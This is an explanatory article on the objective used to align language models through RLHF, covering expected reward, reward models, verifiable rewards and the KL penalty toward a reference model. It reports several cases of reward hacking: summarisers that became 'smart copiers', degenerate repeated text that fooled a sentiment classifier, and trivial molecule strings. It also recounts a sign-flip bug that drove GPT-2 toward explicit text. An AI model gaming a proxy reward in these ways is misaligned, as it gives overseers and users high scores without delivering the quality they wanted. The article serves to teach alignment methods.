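# Expected reward and closeness to the base model: the objective used to align language models

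## A language model as a policy and the reward it earns on average

Companies train large language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a network that predicts how a text continues. This network writes fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from early work with GPT, in which the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and responded, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Later stages correct this. In one of the most common, a scoring rule gives every answer a number, and training changes the model to raise the average score. The usual version also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the model it started from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT,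 has this form.

The objective has two terms, an average reward and a penalty for distance from the base model. The designers express what they want through the average reward, and defining it involves several decisions that are easy to miss.

### From tokens to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The user supplies a prompt, x, and the model produces a response, y. At each position in the response, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

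The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the first token of a response has probability 0.4, the second has probability 0.5 given the first, and the end marker has probability 0.9 given both, the response has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Long responses are all improbable, even when each token is likely. A sequence of a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003.

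The designers can adjust these probabilities without changing the network by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature, τ, before the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At τ = 0.5 they become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 the top token has 0.95. At τ = 10 the four probabilities are nearly equal. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token and tends to give generic, repetitive text. Sampling at τ = 1 instead produces an odd token fairly often, because there are so many of them, even though each is improbable.

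A model's sampling distribution is the set of probabilities with which it produces its responses at a given temperature. The same network has a different sampling distribution at each temperature, so its average score is defined only once the temperature is fixed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work, built the temperature into the model. It divided the starting model's logits by a temperature below 1 (0.7 for the style tasks) and treated the result as a new model, sampled at temperature τ = 1.

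### The same model as a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes so as to receive more. Its central object is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A thermostat follows a very simple policy. It turns the heater on with probability 1 when the temperature is below 70°F. A language model is already a policy, without any change to the network. The situation is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

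Treating a language model as a policy changes the standard for judging it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that a generative model is supposed to capture a varied distribution of samples, while a policy is supposed to choose the best action. Much of the trouble with reward training comes from requiring one network to do both.

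Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is also much simpler than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an action changes the situation and the system must plan for what follows. In RLHF, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the whole response receives one reward. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because each pull of the lever is independent of the others. Some authors, including Jurafsky and Martin, instead treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as the situation. Both descriptions give the same average reward when there is a single score at the end and no discount for its arriving late.

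Training involves several versions of one network, and papers name them inconsistently. The base model is the pretrained network before any later training. The policy, π, is the network being trained, whose weights change at every step. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood when reward training began. Designers measure distance from this copy, so "close to the base model" is shorthand for close to the reference policy, which is often not the base model. Lambert describes it as typically the instruction-tuned model, which is a base model further trained on written examples of good answers. Even in the 2019 experiments, the starting point for the style tasks was GPT-2 after extra training on a collection of books, with the temperature change applied as well.

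### Where the reward comes from

A reward function r takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). Nobody can write down such a function for most of what people want from a language model, and people can't reliably supply the numbers by hand either. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that their labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked them to pick the best of four responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a talk from the course that goes with the book, shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Choosing the better poem is much easier than deciding whether it deserves a 6.2 or a 6.8.

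To get from choices to numbers, designers assume that every response has a hidden score and that people choose between two responses with a probability that depends on the difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. To build a reward model, the designers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts.

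Only differences between scores matter in the formula, Lambert notes, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. It also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, since every policy's average moves by the same amount. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much they care. If nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo, the gap between the two scores is large, even though little is at stake.

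The other main source is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking, for example, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward is the share of responses that pass. Lambert traces the spread of verifiable rewards through published training recipes. Training for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, ended with a small stage that used them on about 10,000 prompts. Such training was the core of DeepSeek R1's recipe in 2025, which ended with a stage that combined checks with reward models.

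The true reward is the quality that the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training optimises. In experiments that use a trusted scorer to supply the true reward, researchers often call it the gold reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also uses that term for the objective that people actually hold. In a board game the true and proxy rewards are the same, because winning can be observed, but Jurafsky and Martin describe a model of human preferences as only a noisy surrogate.

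### Expected reward

With a policy and a reward function in hand, the first term of the objective is short:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompt set and y drawn from π(· | x)

E stands for the expected value, an average that weights each case by its probability. Here a case is a prompt and a possible response to it, and J averages the scores of those responses. Nobody computes J exactly because there are too many possible responses. The style experiments of 2019 used continuations of only 24 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that allows roughly 10¹¹³ different texts. Training software instead estimates J by sampling a batch of responses and averaging their scores.

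Supervised training, the method of pretraining and instruction tuning, maximises something that looks similar:

E[log π(y | x)], with x and y both drawn from a dataset

Supervised training and J differ in where the response y comes from. In supervised training, a person or another model has already written y, and the network learns to give it a high probability. At each position the software supplies the dataset's preceding tokens, whatever the network would have produced there, so the network never has to continue from its own mistakes. Under J, the network generates the response that is scored, so it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Supervised training also requires someone who can write a good response, while J only requires a person or program that can recognise one. Finally, the supervised measure depends only on the probability of the recorded text, so it is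 the same whether the remaining probability lies on good paraphrases or on nonsense. J is higher when that probability lies on good paraphrases, because it averages the reward over all the responses the network might produce.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take one prompt with four possible responses:

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Proxy reward | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|---|
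| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.52 |

The reference policy earns an average reward of 1.52. D has twice the reward of any other response but contributes almost nothing to this average because the policy rarely produces it. If each response is a single token, sampling from the same network at τ = 0.5 changes the four probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.0003, and the average reward falls to 1.34. Greedy decoding from that network always gives A and earns 1.

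The example also shows how supervised training differs from training on reward. If a dataset contains the four responses in the proportions 50, 30, 19 and 1, supervised training can at best reproduce those proportions. J has no target proportions, and because the rewards are fixed, training can raise the average only by moving probability towards responses with higher rewards. It can estimate the direction of such a change, the gradient of J, from sampled responses and their scores.

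### What the formula takes for granted

Writing an alignment goal as J(π) relies on four assumptions, none of which is obviously right: that one number can represent the worth of a response, that the average of those numbers is the right summary, that a fixed collection of prompts represents how the model is used, and that scoring the text can replace scoring its effects.

A reward model has to give each response a single score, even though people disagree about which responses are better. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from well-known projects, including one in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% of the time and another in which they agreed 72% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four responses, they agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If 72% of people prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model gives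 a gap of 0.94 between their scores. The gap is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly one way, or a firm majority faces a minority that finds the preferred response offensive. No set of scores can faithfully represent preferences that run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

A more philosophical objection, made in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that a scalar reward rules out goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, meaning that no rate of exchange exists between them. A single score for helpfulness and harmlessness sets such a rate, even if nobody has thought about it. One reply is that training has to set a rate somehow, because each update makes a given response more or less probable. If the designer doesn't decide how much harm outweighs how much help, the rate is set by accident.

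Averaging looks more dangerous because rare, severe failures barely change the average. Suppose that one response in 10,000 deserves a reward of −100 because it contains medical advice that would kill someone. That response lowers J by only 0.01, yet a service that answers a million prompts a day would give the lethal advice about 100 times a day. In the four-response example, a policy can offset the 0.01 loss in J by moving one percentage point of probability from A to B, which no user would notice.

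Such a response would rarely appear in training either. At the batch size of 512 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarisation, about one batch in twenty would contain one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this problem in general terms and proposes sampling low-reward responses on purpose.

Other researchers replace the average itself. One replacement is conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst fraction of outcomes. For the reference policy in the example, the worst 1% of outcomes are all A, so their mean reward is 1. If the lethal response takes 0.0001 of A's probability, that mean drops to −0.01, a fall a hundred times as large as the fall in J. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains with this measure and reports better results than standard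 RLHF on its own evaluations. Some methods give harm a separate score and cap its average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) objects that such a cap guarantees nothing about the worst cases, and instead compares the whole distribution of harm with that of the reference policy.

The classic defence of averaging, which also justifies using a single number, comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern imposed four conditions on preferences between gambles. Any two gambles can be compared. Preferences do not form cycles. Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse their order. If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. *Settling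 the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses the theorem to work out exactly when goals reduce to reward. On this view, the mistake in the lethal example is the reward of −100. Designers who would not accept such a response once in 10,000 for any ordinary improvement in style should have set the reward to −1,000,000, and then J would have fallen by 100.

This is a good defence of the formula but a weak one of how it is used in practice, because the theorem concerns numbers that encode how someone trades off gambles, while Bradley-Terry scores encode how reliably people pick one text over another. If people prefer a harmless answer to a lethal one 9,999 times out of 10,000, the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores is 9.2. A gap of 100 would correspond to odds of e¹⁰⁰ to one, which no set of comparisons could establish. Designers who want a gap that large have to set it by hand.

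Some designers would reject the fourth condition and accept no probability of serious harm in return for any amount of helpfulness. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for such cases, in which rewards are ordered lists and the second entry is used only to break ties in the first. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that rewards with several dimensions also fail to express some tasks.

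The assumption of a fixed set of prompts is easier to defend. J weights each kind of prompt by its share of the training set, so a kind that makes up a thousandth of the set contributes a thousandth of the average, however important it is. But the best response to one prompt does not depend on how often another appears, so a policy flexible enough to treat each prompt separately would have the same optimum under any weighting that leaves none out. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so the mix matters in practice. Designers can change the mix, but they cannot include prompts nobody thought of. InstructGPT's reward training used 31,000 prompts, and its successors answer hundreds of millions of people. The assumption fits conversations less well, because a response influences what the user writes next. Lambert notes that designers can model several turns as one longer problem.

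A reward based on labelers' judgments may also miss the consequences of a text. A labeler usually judges a summary without studying the original article in full. Ziegler and colleagues found that after 60,000 comparisons, their summarisation models had become "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers significantly preferred the results even to human-written reference summaries. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for it as a shortcut. The higher score therefore doesn't establish that the summaries served readers better.

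There are still good reasons to score the text rather than its consequences. Consequences arrive late and have many causes, and waiting to see whether medical advice is lethal could let someone die. A reward based on what users did afterwards would also reward the policy for influencing them. Verifiable rewards take some consequences into account, because running a program tests what it does and not only how it reads, but the test covers only what its author thought to check.

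### The policy with the highest average

If all four assumptions hold, the best policy in the example gives D probability 1, and J is then 4. Moving a small amount of probability ε from A to D raises J by 3ε, and moving it from B or C to D raises J by 2ε, so any policy that gives some probability to a response other than D can be improved.

Korbak and colleagues state that if one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives it every time, and if several tie for the highest, it gives only those responses. Without D in the list, B and C would tie at 2, and a policy that always answered B would score as well as one that used both. Variety therefore does not raise J, even among equally good answers. Researchers use the term "distribution collapse" for this concentration of probability. Better exploration would not prevent it, because it maximizes J. It would happen even if D were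 truly the best response, with no error in the reward. If the 4 is a mistake, the outcome is worse, because the policy then always gives a bad answer that the reference policy produced once in a hundred samples.

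## Why the policy is kept close to the model it started from

Designers usually prevent this outcome by subtracting a penalty from the average reward. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty. There are four main arguments for using it, two of which would still apply if the reward function were perfect.

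### From control theory to GPT-2

The penalty is older than large language models. Emanuel Todorov and others developed KL control, a branch of control theory, from 2007 onwards. In KL control, an agent maximises its reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy, which is a default way of acting. Early algorithms used simple priors, such as the agent's own policy from the previous round of training or a policy that chose every action equally often. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used a network that had already learned from data as its prior.

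Their network composed melodies. It had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and it had a bad habit: 63% of its notes belonged to some excessively repeated run. Jaques and colleagues froze one copy of it and trained another with reinforcement learning, using rewards for rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They maximised

E[r]/c − KL(policy, frozen copy)

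Multiplying this by c gives E[r] − c × KL, so their constant c plays the same role as β does now. They called their music rules "an incomplete measure of task success" and relied on the frozen copy for everything the rules didn't cover.

Repeated notes fell to almost nothing, and in the two better versions of the method the share of notes that belonged to a motif rose from 6% to about 75%. A network trained on the rules alone, with no penalty, drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, the same as picking at random from the 38 possible actions. In 192 paired ratings, listeners clearly preferred all the penalised versions to the original network. They did not hear the network trained on rules alone, so the ratings show that the rules improved the music but not how much staying close to the original network contributed.

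Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model and human judgment. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, gave it excerpts from books, and trained it to continue them in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Each task needed only 5,000 comparisons. The policy's reward was the reward model's score minus β × log(π/π_ref), whose average is the KL penalty. In these runs, the software adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

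Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the output varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, qualities they had not asked the labelers to judge. A fourth argument is that the penalty helps preserve abilities outside the task, which matter more for a general assistant than for a model that only writes cheerful text.

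### Collapse onto a few responses

Korbak and colleagues argue from the mathematics of the objective:

1. Training on expected reward pushes the policy towards giving all its probability to the top-scoring response, or to several that tie.
2. A language model should be able to produce a range of responses.
3. So the objective needs something besides expected reward, even if the reward contains no errors.

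The first premise follows from the definition of J, as in the four-response example. Training also tends to narrow the policy even where doing so doesn't increase J. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned policies often settle on a small subset of equally rewarded solutions.

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy trained without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For this test, they replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the reward was the log odds that a text was positive. The policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier assigned such text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

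The second premise is open to dispute. Someone who wants a document translated needs only one translation, so a policy that always produced the best one would seem ideal. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for this in translation and summarisation, but they give two reasons to keep a full distribution. First, the spread of probability over competing answers shows how uncertain the model is, and these estimates are well calibrated in larger models, which makes them safer to use where mistakes are serious. Second, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution do better. Self-consistency, for example, samples many chains of reasoning and returns the most common answer. In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate that agrees best with the other samples.

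The point about uncertainty is sound, but the point about decoding is weaker because it assumes that the model's most probable answer is unreliable. If the reward were perfect and training reached the optimum, the most probable answer would be the best one, and voting among several answers would not improve on it.

Recent work on verifiable rewards offers a better reply. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Under all five training recipes they tried, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. They trace the drop to the loss of distinct strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training reinforces or suppresses together. These groups largely match what a person would call different solution methods. If they are right, a model needs several ways of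 reaching an answer even when it has to give only one. This failure differs somewhat from the one Korbak and colleagues describe. A policy at the true maximum of J would have the highest accuracy, but here the loss of strategies seems to damage training long before the policy reaches any optimum.

Two of the five recipes included a penalty for divergence from a reference, and those runs also collapsed. Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty can always prevent the policy from concentrating on one strategy. If the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β, even the optimum of the penalised objective gives that strategy nearly all the probability.

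In other studies the penalty does preserve variety, but it lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without the penalty. With it, a reasonably capable base model keeps some diversity, but its accuracy on the training tasks is lower than without the penalty. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with β at 0.3 had a diversity score of 0.93 on a task called PantryPlan, compared with 0.91 at the start, and solved 83% of the problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, it solved 21% with the same β, while a rival method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training solved 82%.

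The collapse argument is also incomplete because it supports only variety, and a policy can be varied without being close to the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probability and doesn't refer to any other model. The samples became a little less uniform but stayed just as meaningless ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), and their classifier score was about the same. A designer who wants to keep the policy close to one particular model needs a further reason, either in the limits of the reward or in what that model contains.

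### Where a learned reward is reliable

One reason is that designers fit the reward model to people's judgments of particular texts, usually ones produced by the reference policy, so its accuracy on very different text is unknown. Training pushes the policy toward any text that scores high, and some high scores on text nobody has rated are the reward model's mistakes. The policy should therefore keep producing text similar to what people rated.

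Labelers' judgments cover only a small part of the texts a policy could produce. In the style experiments, labelers made 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, so they saw 20,000 short texts. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of text once in a million samples, the chance that even one example appeared among those 20,000 is about 2%. A policy trained without a penalty can learn to produce that kind of text every time because it scores highly, even though labelers probably never judged an example.

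*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states the mismatch formally. The reward model learns from pairs with the distribution

D_train(x, y) = ρ_label(x) × π_ref(y | x)

and then scores pairs with the distribution

D_θ(x, y) = ρ(x) × π_θ(y | x)

where ρ_label and ρ are the distributions of prompts in labelling and in use, and π_θ is the policy being trained. Both factors differ. A penalty on the policy can narrow the gap between the responses, but it has no effect on the gap between the prompts. If users bring questions that the labelers never saw, the reward may be unreliable even for a policy that has hardly moved.

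Designers could instead update the reward model as the policy changes, without limiting how far the policy moves from the base model. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. For summarisation, labelers preferred the results to those from a fixed reward model about 65% of the time, but retraining made no difference on the style tasks.

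In practice, continuous updating was hard to manage. OpenAI's summary mentions a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and receiving its label, and the team often didn't discover that label quality had slipped until a run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues eventually recommended working in batches, in which designers train the policy against a frozen reward model, collect labels on the new policy's output, and repeat. The reward model is still fixed within each batch. Updating it between batches therefore lets the policy move further in total, but each move still needs to be limited.

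The argument is strongest for learned rewards, and later experiments have measured how far a policy can move from its starting model before true quality falls. The argument is much weaker when a program checks the answer, because the program compares the final number with the correct one, however strange the surrounding text is.

### What the reward leaves out

Even a reward model that predicted the labelers' choices perfectly could omit something important. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to choose "the most positive and happy continuation" and to treat offensive content as strongly negative. They did not ask whether the continuation followed from the excerpt, kept the same characters or was grammatical. The reference policy already gives most of its probability to text with those qualities, so staying close to it adds these unwritten requirements. Ziegler and colleagues say that in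 the style tasks the penalty was part of the definition of the task.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what can happen when the policy isn't kept close to the base model. A model trained only to avoid toxic text can end up producing a single sequence that makes no sense but still satisfies the reward because it isn't toxic.

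Several researchers have tried to keep text coherent by adding hand-written rewards for fluency. This is reasonable for any one requirement, but it is hard to know when the list of requirements is complete. In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters, with rewards for chemical validity, ease of synthesis and resemblance to a drug. They then noticed that the model could score well by writing just "N" or a long row of carbon atoms, which nobody had thought to forbid, so they added penalties for strings that were too short and for too many carbons in a row.

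The same experiment also shows that closeness is a limited substitute for a complete list. With both the frozen copy and the added penalties, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the molecules became simpler and their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues suggest that this is partly because carbon was very common in the original data. A simple chain of carbons is not far from the reference policy, so it incurs only a small penalty.

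The penalty also cannot preserve only the reference policy's good qualities. The starting model in the summarisation experiments wrote natural-looking summaries, but when Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of them from each of two datasets, only 6 in each were accurate. After training, the figures were 26 and 29. The policy had to move away from the starting model to become accurate, and the penalty discouraged that change as much as any other of the same size. The argument for staying close to the reference policy is strongest when that policy is already good at everything except what the reward measures.

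### Abilities that the reward does not test

A language model uses the same weights to write poems, translate Finnish and fix code. Reward training changes those weights using scores from a limited set of prompts, so the policy can lose an ability that those prompts don't require, such as translating Finnish, without any change in J. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and one way to limit it is to keep the policy close to a model that still has the ability.

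The software computes the penalty on the same prompts as the reward, so a policy could in principle match the reference policy exactly on all of them and still have lost its ability to write Finnish. InstructGPT had a milder version of this problem, as it became worse on public language benchmarks during training. Lambert describes how its designers addressed this by adding a term to the objective, alongside the usual penalty, that rewarded the policy for still assigning high probability to documents from the pretraining data. This term measures retention more directly because it uses text from outside the reward training.

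In the penalty's favor, real networks rarely change so selectively. Lambert cites experiments in which forgetting on old tasks closely tracked the KL divergence measured on the new one. These results make divergence a useful warning sign of forgetting, but they are weaker evidence that adding a penalty would prevent it.

A more general objection to all four arguments is that the best policy may be far from the reference policy, and a penalty that prevents bad departures will prevent good ones too. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general questions and programming problems. Without any constraint, the reward rose and then suddenly fell, while the KL divergence increased sharply. With a fixed KL penalty, training was stable, but both divergence and reward levelled off early.

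Their alternative keeps the reference model but drops the distance penalty. After the policy writes a response, the reference model is instructed to repeat it word for word or, if something is wrong, to make the smallest possible correction. Training then nudges the policy towards the corrected version if that version earns a higher reward. The policy moved steadily further from its starting point, and its reward kept rising. This result is encouraging for the argument from unstated requirements, because it suggests that a reference model can keep responses coherent by editing them, without tying the policy to the reference model's habits. The method does less for retention, since the reference model also edits only responses to the training prompts.

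### The sign-flip bug

An accident during the 2019 experiments separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the reward more cleanly than any planned test. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish. The penalised reward is

r − β log(π/π_ref)

and reversing all of it gives −r + β log(π/π_ref), which pays the policy for moving away from normal text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Jai and Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an educational video, offer a plausible reconstruction: one inverted quantity entered the calculation in two places, so the penalty flipped twice and the score only once. OpenAI has not published the details. The result would be

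−r − β log(π/π_ref)

which rewards whatever the labelers disliked most and still penalises departures from fluent English.

The labelers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy soon produced only explicit text, however innocent the opening. On Jai and Writer's account, the labelers made this worse by rating it low, because each low rating taught the reward model more about what they disliked, and the reversed sign rewarded the policy for producing it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They wrote that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested that labelers should have a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

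The penalty had worked as intended throughout. It depends only on how probable a text is under the policy and under the reference policy, and GPT-2, which had been trained on millions of web pages, could write explicit prose well. Staying close to it kept the text fluent but had no bearing on whether anyone wanted the text. The penalty arguably made the outcome worse, because a reversed reward alone would probably have led to a useless model that produced noise, whereas the penalty kept the model competent while it was trained toward the wrong goal. Ziegler and colleagues had relied on the penalty to keep the text both coherent and on topic, but it preserved only coherence, since the model answered every opening with pornography.

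## Measuring how far a policy has moved with KL divergence

The penalty in most of these experiments is a multiple of the KL divergence, which takes its name from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For one prompt x, the divergence of the policy from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The sum runs over every possible response y. The log ratio is positive for responses the policy gives more often than the reference policy does and negative for those it gives less often. KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

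Suppose that training has changed the probabilities of the four responses in the earlier example:

| Response | π_ref | π | Log ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.137 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.299 |

The average reward has risen from 1.52 to 2.00, and the policy's KL divergence from the base model is 0.30 nats. Individual terms in the KL sum can be negative, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

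*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes KL divergence in terms of how easily someone could tell which of the two models wrote a response. It is the average amount of evidence that a response written by the policy gives that the policy wrote it. A typical response multiplies the odds in favor of the policy by only 1.35 at 0.30 nats, but by 22,000 at 10 nats.

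Papers usually also average the divergence over prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. For example, a policy that has moved by 20 nats on one prompt in twenty and hasn't moved on the others has an average divergence of 1 nat.

### The two directions

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses. For the policy in the table it is 0.26, close to the 0.30 in the other direction, but the two values can differ greatly. A policy that gives D half the time, with the other three responses in their old proportions, has KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 1.61 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.64. If the policy instead never gives A and keeps the other three in proportion, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.69 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite.

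The objective uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which heavily penalizes producing responses that are very unlikely under the reference policy. The penalty for dropping a response is much smaller. A response that the policy never gives adds nothing to the sum, so dropping A increases the divergence only because its probability has to go to other responses. The other three responses become twice as likely, which makes the divergence log 2, or 0.69 nats. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, derives the general rule that keeping only one group of outputs, in their old proportions, gives a divergence of −log of the group's original probability. A model that solves a problem by two methods equally often can therefore stop using either one with a divergence of 0.69 nats.

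A policy that collapses onto a single long text has a larger KL divergence. If the base model gives each token of a hundred-token response probability 0.9, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of 10.5 nats. So the penalty discourages a policy from repeating one text word for word much more than it discourages losing a whole style or method.

Many papers call the objective's KL direction reverse KL and describe it as "mode-seeking", because a model fitted this way often settles on one cluster of likely outputs. They call the other direction forward KL, or "mode-covering". The contrast appears when the model cannot represent the target distribution exactly (*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, 2026). GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that these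 labels are a poor guide to reward training, where the reward and the penalty together determine the target policy. With a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, both directions tend to favour a concentrated policy.

Experiments have not settled which direction works better either. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite, but it measured distance from an altered version of the current policy. Forward KL penalised the policy only for discarding plausible tokens, while reverse KL forced it to imitate the altered version, which was never meant to be ideal. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026)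 compared the directions as limits on each training step and found that forward KL gave steadier learning but a worse final model. Since these experiments measured distance from different models, they don't show which direction is better for staying close to a fixed reference policy.

### Responses the reference policy never gives

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability and the policy gives it any positive probability, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is infinite, which no finite reward can offset. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to some alternatives because, as long as it is finite, anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

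The softmax function gives every token some probability, however, so exact zeros appear only when the designers restrict sampling, for example to the fifty most likely tokens. More often the reference probability is tiny and the divergence is large but finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

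The temperature of the reference policy also has a large effect on the divergence. With the reference policy at τ = 1, the divergence of the trained policy in the table is 0.30 nats. If each response is a single token, lowering the reference policy's temperature to τ = 0.5 raises the divergence of the same trained policy to 0.90 nats. At τ = 0.1 the divergence is 7.6 nats, because the reference policy almost always gives A.

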